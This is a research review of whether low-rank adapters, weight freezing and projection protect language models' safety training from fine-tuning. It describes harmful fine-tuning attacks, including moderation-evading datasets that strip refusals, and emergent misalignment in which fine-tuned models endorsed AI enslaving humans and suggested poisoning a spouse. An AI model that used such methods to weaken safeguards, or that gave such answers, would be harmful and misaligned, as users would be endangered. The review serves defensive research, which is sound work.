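# Whether restricting which weights fine-tuning can change protects safety training

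## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and the ways to restrict it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, arranged in grids called matrices. The matrices are grouped into layers. A prompt enters the first layer as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies those lists by its matrices and passes the result on, and the last layer's output sets the probability of each possible next piece of text. To train the model, developers run example text through it and adjust the weights slightly to make that text more likely.

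Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a model language and gives it most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could do harm. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Fine-tuning is further training, often by someone else and on a much smaller dataset, that adapts the model to a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only good answers on the new data and does nothing to preserve the model's refusals.

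Most work on the problem starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. They trained each model for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies forbid. The share of requests that got a fully compliant, harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly, another harmless dataset, weakened both models' safety training somewhat less.

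Both models are now outdated, and the size of the effect has turned out to depend heavily on the training settings and the data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, cut the rate of unsafe answers after training on Dolly from 16% to about 5% just by choosing gentler settings, with no loss of usefulness. On a third harmless dataset, ORCA, they saw almost no erosion of safety. The damage is not inevitable, but it still occurs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report models that answered almost none of the harmful requests at first and up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples.

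Researchers haven't settled which harmless examples weaken safety training. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, built a filter to find them. Llama 3.1 answered 3.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before fine-tuning, 18.5% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, and 39% after training on the 1,000 that the filter flagged. Guo and colleagues sorted examples by how much they conflict with safety training, and found that the low-conflict ones weakened refusals about as much as the high-conflict ones.

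If fine-tuning does its damage by moving weights, an obvious remedy is to limit which weights it may move, or how.

### The restrictions in one notation

Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W in a safety-trained model with W + ΔW, where the update ΔW is a matrix containing the change to each weight. Each restriction is a constraint on ΔW.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size, training can set all 16,777,216 numbers freely.

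A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small trainable addition to a frozen matrix W. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes this update as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r caps the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. At rank 1, every row of ΔW is a multiple of a single row, and at rank 2, every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. At rank 16, the 4096 by 4096 matrix needs 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the full count. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the safety-trained model.

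Hu and colleagues designed these adapters to make fine-tuning cheaper, not to protect refusals. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, adapters cut the trainable numbers by a factor of 10,000 and the memory for training by a factor of three. Despite the 0.78% figure, W + BA can differ from W everywhere, because the product BA will usually have a non-zero entry in every position. The rank limits the number of directions in which the matrix can move, but not how far it moves along them. Experiments are needed to show whether adapters protect refusals anyway, and Guo and colleagues found a benefit that faded as the fine-tuning data grew.

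Freezing prevents chosen weights, layers or directions from changing. A mask M freezes individual weights. It is a matrix of the same shape as the weight matrix, with a 1 for each frozen weight and a 0 for the rest. The update ΔW then becomes (1 − M) ⊙ ΔW, where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The natural candidates for freezing are the safety-critical weights, those whose removal or change damages refusal much more than general ability. If there are few of them, fine-tuning can still use nearly the whole matrix for the new task.

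Freezing whole layers is a coarse way to restrict fine-tuning. It sets ΔW = 0 for every matrix in the chosen layers and leaves the other layers unrestricted. Engineers trained only part of a network long before anyone thought of it as a safeguard. For example, one baseline in the LoRA paper adapts only the last two layers of GPT-2.

Projection splits a fine-tuning update into the part within a chosen set of directions and the part outside it, so that one can be kept and the other discarded. An arrow pointing north-east splits in the same way into an eastward part and a northward part. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the chosen directions, and P = UUᵀ, then PΔW is the part of the update ΔW within those directions and ΔW − PΔW is the part outside them. Here the chosen directions form a safety subspace, a set of directions in weight space that is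 supposed to control safety behaviour and little else.

Methods differ over which part of a fine-tuning update to keep. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe LoRA as using the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training to define a safety subspace. When an adapter's update differs too much in direction from that subspace, Safe LoRA projects the update onto it. Some other methods reviewed in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) do roughly the reverse and remove whatever part of the update conflicts with safety. The disagreement makes some sense, since the first approach identifies safe directions for changing the weights and the second identifies dangerous ones. But it suggests that researchers don't yet agree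 on what "the safety subspace" is.

### Two premises behind every restriction

The restrictions rest on two assumptions. The localisation premise is that safety behaviour is located in identifiable weights, layers or directions. The preservation premise is that the behaviour survives if fine-tuning leaves those parts unchanged. Plain LoRA relies on both premises more loosely than the other restrictions do, because its users don't choose which parts to protect and only hope that such a narrow update will happen to miss them.

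The idea that refusal is localised has decent support. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that trace refusal to a single direction in a model's internal signals, to a run of middle layers that recognise malicious requests, and to the first few words of an answer. But Kim, Won and colleagues argue that safety is spread across many entries in the raw weights. In an invented example, refusal depends on the sum of the top-left and bottom-right weights in a 2 by 2 matrix. Freezing only the top-left weight would not protect refusal, because training could still change the sum through the bottom-right one. Kim, Won and colleagues propose rewriting the matrix in new coordinates, chosen so that such a combination becomes a single number, and freezing that number.

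Even if the weights responsible for refusal are found, freezing them can still fail to preserve it, because a model's answer depends on all its layers. As another example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal at the output exceeds its compliance signal, and safety training has left these at 5 and 3. If every weight that produces the refusal signal is frozen, fine-tuning can still raise the compliance signal to 7 by changing other weights. The model then complies, even though its refusal signal is still 5.

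Guo and colleagues observed something close to this. They measured the two signals in each layer after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, much as before, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. If refusal is overridden rather than erased, it should be easy to restore, and it was. A few safety examples restored it, and starting each answer with a stock refusal phrase cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% without changing any weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly describes safety behaviour as shifting to less influential regions of the weights rather than disappearing.

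Locating a behaviour in particular weights also does not show that freezing them will protect it. To locate a behaviour, researchers typically alter or restore one component and check whether the behaviour disappears or returns. A positive result shows that changing this component can switch the behaviour on or off while the rest of the network stays the same. For a freeze to work as a defence, no change elsewhere in the network can be able to switch the behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues made a version of this point about factual knowledge, arguing that success in editing a component does not show that the component was necessary or the best one to edit. Lee and colleagues extend the argument to refusal, having found that harmful training could weaken it through the layers that a freeze left trainable.

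### Benign, contaminated and harmful data

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes a training set by p, the share of it that is harmful. Fine-tuning is benign when p = 0, contaminated when the data mixes harmful and harmless examples (0 < p < 1), and harmful when every example is harmful (p = 1).

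Fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusals as a side effect of learning something else, so a restriction only has to block that side effect. But harmful examples train the model to give harmful answers, and training will tend to find any way to weaken refusals that the restriction leaves open. A method can therefore pass every benign test and still fail completely on harmful data. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, unrestricted fine-tuning on at most a hundred explicitly harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to about 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama.

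Some fine-tuning datasets mix harmful examples with ordinary ones, and the proportion matters. When Huang and colleagues added harmful examples to a sentiment-classification dataset, harmfulness rose with the proportion added, but classification accuracy hardly changed. A customer who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. The survey also distinguishes users who upload harmful examples by accident, because they can't inspect their data, from those who do it on purpose. This matters for choosing a defense because accidents tend to introduce a small proportion of harmful examples, while an attacker can choose the proportion. Lee and colleagues found that layer freezing helped against a few harmful examples but not against a larger amount.

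Real datasets are harder to sort into these classes than the definitions suggest. Qi and colleagues also wrote a handful of examples that contained no toxic wording but were meant to make the model refuse less. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of them, yet training on them removed most refusals. Such a dataset appears to have p = 0, but its purpose places it with the attacks.

The situations also differ in who can impose a restriction. In a fine-tuning service, a hosted product that trains a model on a customer's data, the customer supplies examples and the provider controls the training run, so the provider can freeze any weights or project any updates it chooses. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls the training and can skip any restriction. Still, Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on the work of Qi and colleagues, warned that selling fine-tuning brings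 the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one.

### How researchers score safety

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when it should refuse. For K harmful requests it is

ASR = (1/K) × [S(answer 1) + … + S(answer K)],

where S is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. All the difficulty is in S.

The quick way to compute S is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and count it as unsafe if it contains none. The alternative is to use a judge, which can be a classifier built for the purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general model with a written rubric. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 against the company's usage policy and counted only the 5s as unsafe. When they reduced GPT-4's grades to harmful or harmless and compared them with their own, agreement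 was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Different scorers can give very different results for the same text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo after one pass over Alpaca, the phrase search counted 44.6% of answers as unsafe, the GPT-4 judge 31.8%, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks mainly for toxic or explicit language, 1.8%. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that found no link. The phrase search counted this as a successful attack because the model had not refused, while the judge rated it harmless. In another case, the model gave full instructions for a cyberattack, but the phrase search counted the answer as a refusal because it included the words "illegal" and "unethical".

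A refusal score measures whether the model still declines, and a harmfulness score measures whether what it wrote is dangerous. Lee and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of those disagreements, the model had not refused but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. A restriction can therefore lower the harmfulness score even when the model refuses far less often than it did before fine-tuning.

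Automated judges can mistake a loss of ability for a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. They recommend always measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety. Results also depend on the choice of test questions. After training on school mathematics, one Llama model scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues examined 150 fine-tuned models for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) and found that even the amount of randomness in how a model picks its words can shift the score substantially. If one restriction beats another by a few points in a single run with a single scorer, that is weak evidence that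 it protects safety better.

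## Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning on harmless data

Many developers already fine-tune with low-rank adapters because they take fewer computing resources. If adapters also preserved refusals, those developers would get that protection without extra work. In a large test by Guo and colleagues on harmless data, adapters appear to preserve refusals, at least when the dataset is small.

Guo and colleagues tested two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started with three versions of each: the model as released, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. They then trained each version on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples, either updating every weight or training a rank-32 adapter. The table shows the attack success rate on Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests, averaged over two runs.

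| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
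| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Training an adapter on 100 examples made both released models refuse slightly more often, while full fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most of their refusals. Full fine-tuning did about as much damage with 100 examples as with 5,000. The damage from adapters grew with the number of examples, and after 5,000 the released Llama answered 44.8% of the harmful requests.

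Extra safety training lowered the starting rate of harmful answers to zero but did not reliably make refusals last through fine-tuning. The Llama with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than the released one under both methods. After LoRA on 5,000 examples, both Qwen versions with extra safety training answered more harmful requests than the released Qwen.

### Why refusals might break so easily

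Guo and colleagues explain these results with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its weights. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal as the target answer. For each one they computed the gradient, which records how much the log-probability of the refusal would change if each weight changed slightly. Multiplying each gradient by itself, entry by entry for every pair of weights, and averaging the results gives a matrix F. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the model's refusal behaviour shifts by roughly

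½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The shift in behaviour is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Moving the weights in some directions changes behaviour far more than moving them in others. Moving them a distance a along one of F's principal directions (its eigenvectors) shifts behaviour by ½λa², where λ is the sensitivity in that direction. Guo and colleagues call the largest λ the sharpness.

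They found that the sensitivity of refusals is concentrated, with the single most sensitive direction holding 49% of the measured total on average, against 27% for answering science questions. Extra safety training made refusals much more stable, cutting the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the sharpness in the last layer by a factor of 11.2, enough for a weight change only 30% as large to do the same damage, while the middle layers kept getting flatter. For science questions, the last layer's sharpness rose by a factor of only 1.2.

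From this they conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this a routing failure. They argue that adapters help by limiting how far the late layers drift, and that the benefit fades as small changes accumulate over a larger dataset.

Some of the sharpening may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the log-probability of the refusal is close to its maximum and its gradient is close to zero. Anything that makes refusal less likely tends to increase both the gradient and the sharpness. That would not explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time, so the location of the change is still informative.

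Guo and colleagues also intervened on the models directly, using activation patching. They gave the safety-trained and fine-tuned models the same harmful request and copied the internal state at one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. They then measured how far the refusal signal exceeded the compliance signal at the start of the answer. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin, and copying in the opposite direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

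The 96.9% is weak evidence of where the change happens. After the final layer, the model only has to convert its state into a score for each possible next word, so copying that state would transfer almost any difference between two models. Better evidence comes from earlier layers, where copying the state had less effect. This suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

The ease of repair also fits the routing account, since retraining would only have to reconnect the model's recognition of harmful requests to its answers. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a stock apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one trained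 on 10,000. Pretraining probably explains part of this drop, since text that opens with an apology often continues as a refusal. But the model with more safety training also seems to have kept more refusal behavior that the apology could reactivate.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* offers some independent support. It compares a model's loss (how improbable the model finds a text) on each harmful request before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of losses had a correlation of 0.99 with LoRA in all three models tested, and of 0.85 to 0.99 with full fine-tuning. On ordinary instructions, the correlations did not exceed 0.55. Both methods therefore preserve much of the pattern of losses on harmful requests. But these correlations do not measure refusal, so a model could keep the same pattern while answering every request.

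### The two methods did not change the model equally

A more serious problem with the comparison is that full fine-tuning badly damaged the released Llama as a whole, while LoRA preserved almost everything about it, including its refusals. The Llama results therefore can't show whether LoRA protects refusals in particular. Guo and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Full fine-tuning cut the released Llama's score from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000. With LoRA, the scores were 68.2 and 65.3.

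Researchers had seen this pattern before they studied it in safety training. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. They measured learning with tests in those subjects and forgetting with tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the model with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509 on the forgetting tests and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414, where a higher score means less forgetting. But models with adapters of rank 16 and 64 also learned less programming than the fully fine-tuned model.

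Biderman and colleagues point out that a model which changes less will trivially forget less. The question is whether an adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning and still forget less. In programming, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning's score of about 0.50 on new problems and forgot less. In mathematics, it forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. These experiments did not involve refusals, and the starting model had no safety training to lose.

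*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) is somewhat more favorable to adapters. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage did not come only from learning less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA caused more forgetting.

The Qwen results from Guo and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two methods at similar losses of general ability. For the version with 256 extra safety examples, full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 points and raised the attack success rate to 72.4%. LoRA on 5,000 examples lowered the score by 2.4 points and raised the attack success rate to 21.2%. This is evidence against the idea that adapters look safe only because they barely change the model.

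But low rank may not be needed for this. Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which lets every weight change but steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights have little effect. Training on 100 examples with ASAM lowered the same Qwen's MMLU score by 1.4 points and left an attack success rate of 18.7%, about the same as LoRA on 5,000 examples. On the released Qwen, LoRA did clearly better, with an attack success rate of 9.1% after 5,000 examples against 32.7% for ASAM after only 100. MMLU is also a crude way to match these runs, because it does not measure how well either model learned the new task.

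### Learning rates can decide the result

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that suits full fine-tuning is usually much too low for an adapter, so a fair comparison has to tune the two separately. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) did this with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium datasets, adapters on all layers learned as well as full fine-tuning. They fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter to store and, in some tests, when each training step used a large batch of examples. The best learning rate for adapters was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about 100 steps.

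Biderman and colleagues, using the same rule as Guo and colleagues for scaling the adapter's output, had also found a factor of about ten between the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues limited LoRA's training by giving it only four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and by using larger batches, which meant fewer training steps. LoRA took about 20 steps on 100 examples and under 800 on 5,000, compared with 25 and 1,250 for full fine-tuning.

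Their learning rate for full fine-tuning was probably too high. It equals the highest of three rates that Kim and colleagues tried on the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. At that rate, the model diverged early in training, and its attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted. The two Llama models may respond differently, but losing 14 points on MMLU after 25 steps on everyday instructions suggests that training was too aggressive.

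Kim and colleagues had already shown that gentler settings prevent much of the damage. They also compared the tuned version of full fine-tuning with LoRA. After training on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered these shares of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard benchmark:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, default settings | 16.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, tuned settings | 4.6% |
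| LoRA | 3.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged weights | 2.5% |

On this model, more than nine tenths of LoRA's apparently strong safety benefit over full fine-tuning came from the poor default settings used for full fine-tuning. With tuned settings for full fine-tuning, LoRA's advantage is about five requests out of 520. The LoRA model and the tuned full fine-tuning model also answered similar shares of a set of complicated but harmless requests (73.3% and 74.8%), so neither was safer merely because it refused everything.

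The averaged version did best. It keeps a running average of the weights that starts from the original model, which prevents sudden shifts without restricting the rank of the update or freezing any weights. Tuning the ordinary settings also helped other models, but it left them less safe than the tuned Llama. Tuning cut the attack success rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for a small Qwen and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3, while averaging brought both to about 3% or less.

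A more tightly controlled experiment shows how easily the learning rate can change the result of a comparison. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, running low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning 15 times each. They decided in advance to treat the methods as equivalent if they differed by less than 2 percentage points. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points (90% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.95), so they could not call the methods equivalent.

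Alderete and colleagues then searched for the best learning rate for each method in the same way and repeated the test. This time LoRA led by 0.37 points, and the whole confidence interval lay inside the margin. The conventional rates already differed by the tenfold ratio, but both were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points in the search and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Correcting the ratio in Guo and colleagues' experiment would therefore not be enough to make it fair. However, Alderete and colleagues measured how accurately a classifier spots unsafe prompts, not whether a chat model keeps refusing them.

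The same problem affects comparisons among adapters. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that, in a re-test of ten LoRA methods, plain LoRA often matched or beat its supposed improvements once each had a suitable learning rate. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA forgot less than the rival adapters in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the exceptions an unusually high learning rate made it forget the most. In safety research, most experiments use a single run with fixed settings, and few researchers have explored the learning rate at all, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

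### Protecting safety, or moving the model less

A rough calculation suggests that a low-rank adapter has enough room to store what would override a model's refusals. Thinking Machines cites a finding that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that training text carries about 1 bit per token (a word or part of a word). A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable weights, so a rank-32 adapter has about 96 million and could store about 190 million bits. Even at a generous 200 tokens each, 5,000 examples contain only about a million bits. If low rank protects refusals, it must do so by changing how far or in which direction training moves the model.

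Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to answer more harmful requests. They also added random noise to the weights, which has no preferred direction and teaches the model nothing. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while the model's usefulness declined only slowly. Refusals seem unusually fragile, so any method that moves the weights less should preserve more of them.

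The change in a model can also be measured from its outputs instead of its weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. In its experiments, this predicted how much a model forgot, whichever training method was used. If that held for refusals, an adapter would protect them only to the extent that it kept the outputs close to the original. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one task, but often with less on another. It had only six data points for each model and task, which is too few to overturn the rule but enough to cast doubt on whether it holds generally.

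Adapters also tend to preserve other abilities when the training data is about refusals. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), LoRA added refusals to a model with almost no loss of general ability, whereas full fine-tuning at too high a learning rate caused severe forgetting. Since adapters tend to preserve refusals when the data is about something else, the simplest explanation is that they preserve whatever the data isn't about, with no special connection to safety.

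The effect of LoRA training on safety varies between studies, even when the data is harmless. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama refused 82% of harmful requests before LoRA training on harmless data and 95% afterwards. *RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports substantial losses of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on school mathematics. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), where the harmless data consisted of preferences between answers, Llama-3.1 8B answered 84.6% of harmful requests after LoRA and 63.3% after full fine-tuning.

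*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) is perhaps the clearest evidence that changing fewer weights does not in itself protect safety training. It compares LoRA with other methods that train few parameters, including two that freeze the model's own weights and train only an artificial prompt placed before the user's text. LoRA improved safety more often than it harmed it. The prompt methods tended to reduce safety, and one made the models less safe in all 11 categories of harm, so a model can lose refusals even when the weights that produced them do not change.

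### A fair comparison at equal task performance

A fair test would use the same learning-rate search for both methods, on data kept apart from the final test. It would repeat each run many times and fix in advance how large a difference counts, as Alderete and colleagues did. The new task should also have a clear score, as mathematics and programming do. It is hard to tell whether two models have learned equally well from a mixed collection of everyday instructions such as Alpaca, which has no such score.

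The researchers would then save each model at many points during training and compare refusals at equal task scores, rather than after equal numbers of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full fine-tuning has an attack success rate of 10% when its task score reaches 60, and 30% when it finishes at 70. LoRA finishes at a score of 60 with a rate of 8%. LoRA's advantage is 22 percentage points between the finished models, but only 2 points at equal task scores. Biderman and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for general knowledge, and the same method would work with harmful requests. The researchers would also have to check that answers remain coherent, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, to avoid counting a broken model as unsafe.

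Comparing the methods at equal task performance would not explain why one was safer. That requires a control in which every weight can change but the model stays as close to the original as it does with LoRA, which weight averaging could provide. Since researchers disagree about which distance predicts forgetting, the control should match LoRA on both weight distance and KL divergence where possible. If LoRA and the control refused equally often at the same task score, LoRA's benefit would come from moving the model less. If LoRA refused more often, its low rank would be helping in some other way. If this advantage did not extend to abilities unrelated to safety, there would be good reason to think that adapters protect refusals in particular.

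## Very small adapters and broad misalignment

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning can cause this. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention in the examples that the code was insecure. Afterwards the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was tired of their husband. It still refused to give a recipe for napalm, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

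When training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, Betley and colleagues call it emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set. Before the training, it almost never did. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when the same code was framed as material for a security course, so the insecure code was not enough by itself.

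Most later experiments use the original scoring method. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. Answers count as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment and about 50 or higher for coherence. Refusal tests can miss emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, ran a standard set of harmful requests on models with emergent misalignment and saw no strong signal, because the training had mostly changed the answers to harmless questions.

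### Shrinking the update to rank one

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), looked for the smallest models and updates that still show the effect. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical, risky financial and reckless extreme-sports advice. This data worked much better. Up to 40% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, whereas the earlier open model trained on insecure code gave coherent answers only 67% of the time.

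Broad misalignment appeared in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and with both full fine-tuning and adapters. A single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights. On a 5120 by 5120 matrix, a common size in that model, such an adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model with risky financial advice, and both a rank-one adapter and a set of rank-32 adapters made it misaligned. They also found that superficial features of the data affected the results. Training on good financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment within about 40 examples and to prevent a second round of bad advice from restoring it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the lengths matched, bad advice could misalign the model again.

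### How one direction can change many answers

A rank-one update is the product of a single column b and a single row a. If h is the list of numbers entering the layer, the layer's output becomes

Wh + (a · h) b,

where a · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, giving one number. The adapter therefore adds the same vector b for every input, and only the amount varies. An adapter of rank r adds r such vectors, each with its own amount, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out for image models. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets the rows as detectors, which respond to some feature of the text, and the columns as the pushes that those detectors trigger.

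Suppose a layer's input has three entries. The first is positive for medical topics and negative for money, the second measures caution, and the third measures how strongly the user is asking for advice. The frozen matrix W passes the input through unchanged, and later layers produce a careful answer whenever the caution entry is positive.

Training on bad medical advice has to make that entry negative for medical questions. With b = (0, −3, 0), two different rows would produce this result. The broad row, a = (0, 0, 0.5), responds to any request for advice, while the narrow row, a = (0.5, 0, 0.25), responds only to medical requests.

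| Question | Input | Output with the broad row | Output with the narrow row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (1, 1, 2) | (1, −2, 2) | (1, −2, 2) |
| Money | (−1, 1, 2) | (−1, −2, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) |

The value of a · h is 1 for the medical question with either row, so both updates fit the training data equally well. For the money question, a · h is 1 with the broad row and 0 with the narrow one, so only the broad row makes the model reckless about money, which never came up in training. Both updates have rank one, so we can't tell from the rank alone how far the misbehaviour will spread.

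Each layer of a real model adds its result to a running total that all later layers read, so the shift of −3 persists unless a later layer cancels it. Those later layers learned in pretraining how reckless people write, and the adapter only has to push the total towards that kind of text. So even an update limited to one direction can change a great deal of the model's behaviour.

The narrow row in the example is also about 12% longer than the broad one, so it takes a slightly larger change to the weights. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment needs a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment does, and is a more stable solution.

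There is direct evidence that trained adapters can push a model the same way on unrelated text as on their training examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied adapters trained on other narrow lessons. It compared the vectors they added while the model read a training example with those they added while it read a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all of them lay along a single line.

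### A direction shared between fine-tunes

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found considerable overlap in the directions in which different harmful datasets push a model. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine rank-one adapters and extracted a "misalignment direction" from its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Removing that direction from the activations of other fine-tuned versions suppressed their misbehaviour too, even when those versions had higher-rank adapters and different training data. A defender might therefore not have to find a separate direction for every harmful dataset. Six of the nine adapters contributed to general misalignment, while two specialised in the subject of the training data.

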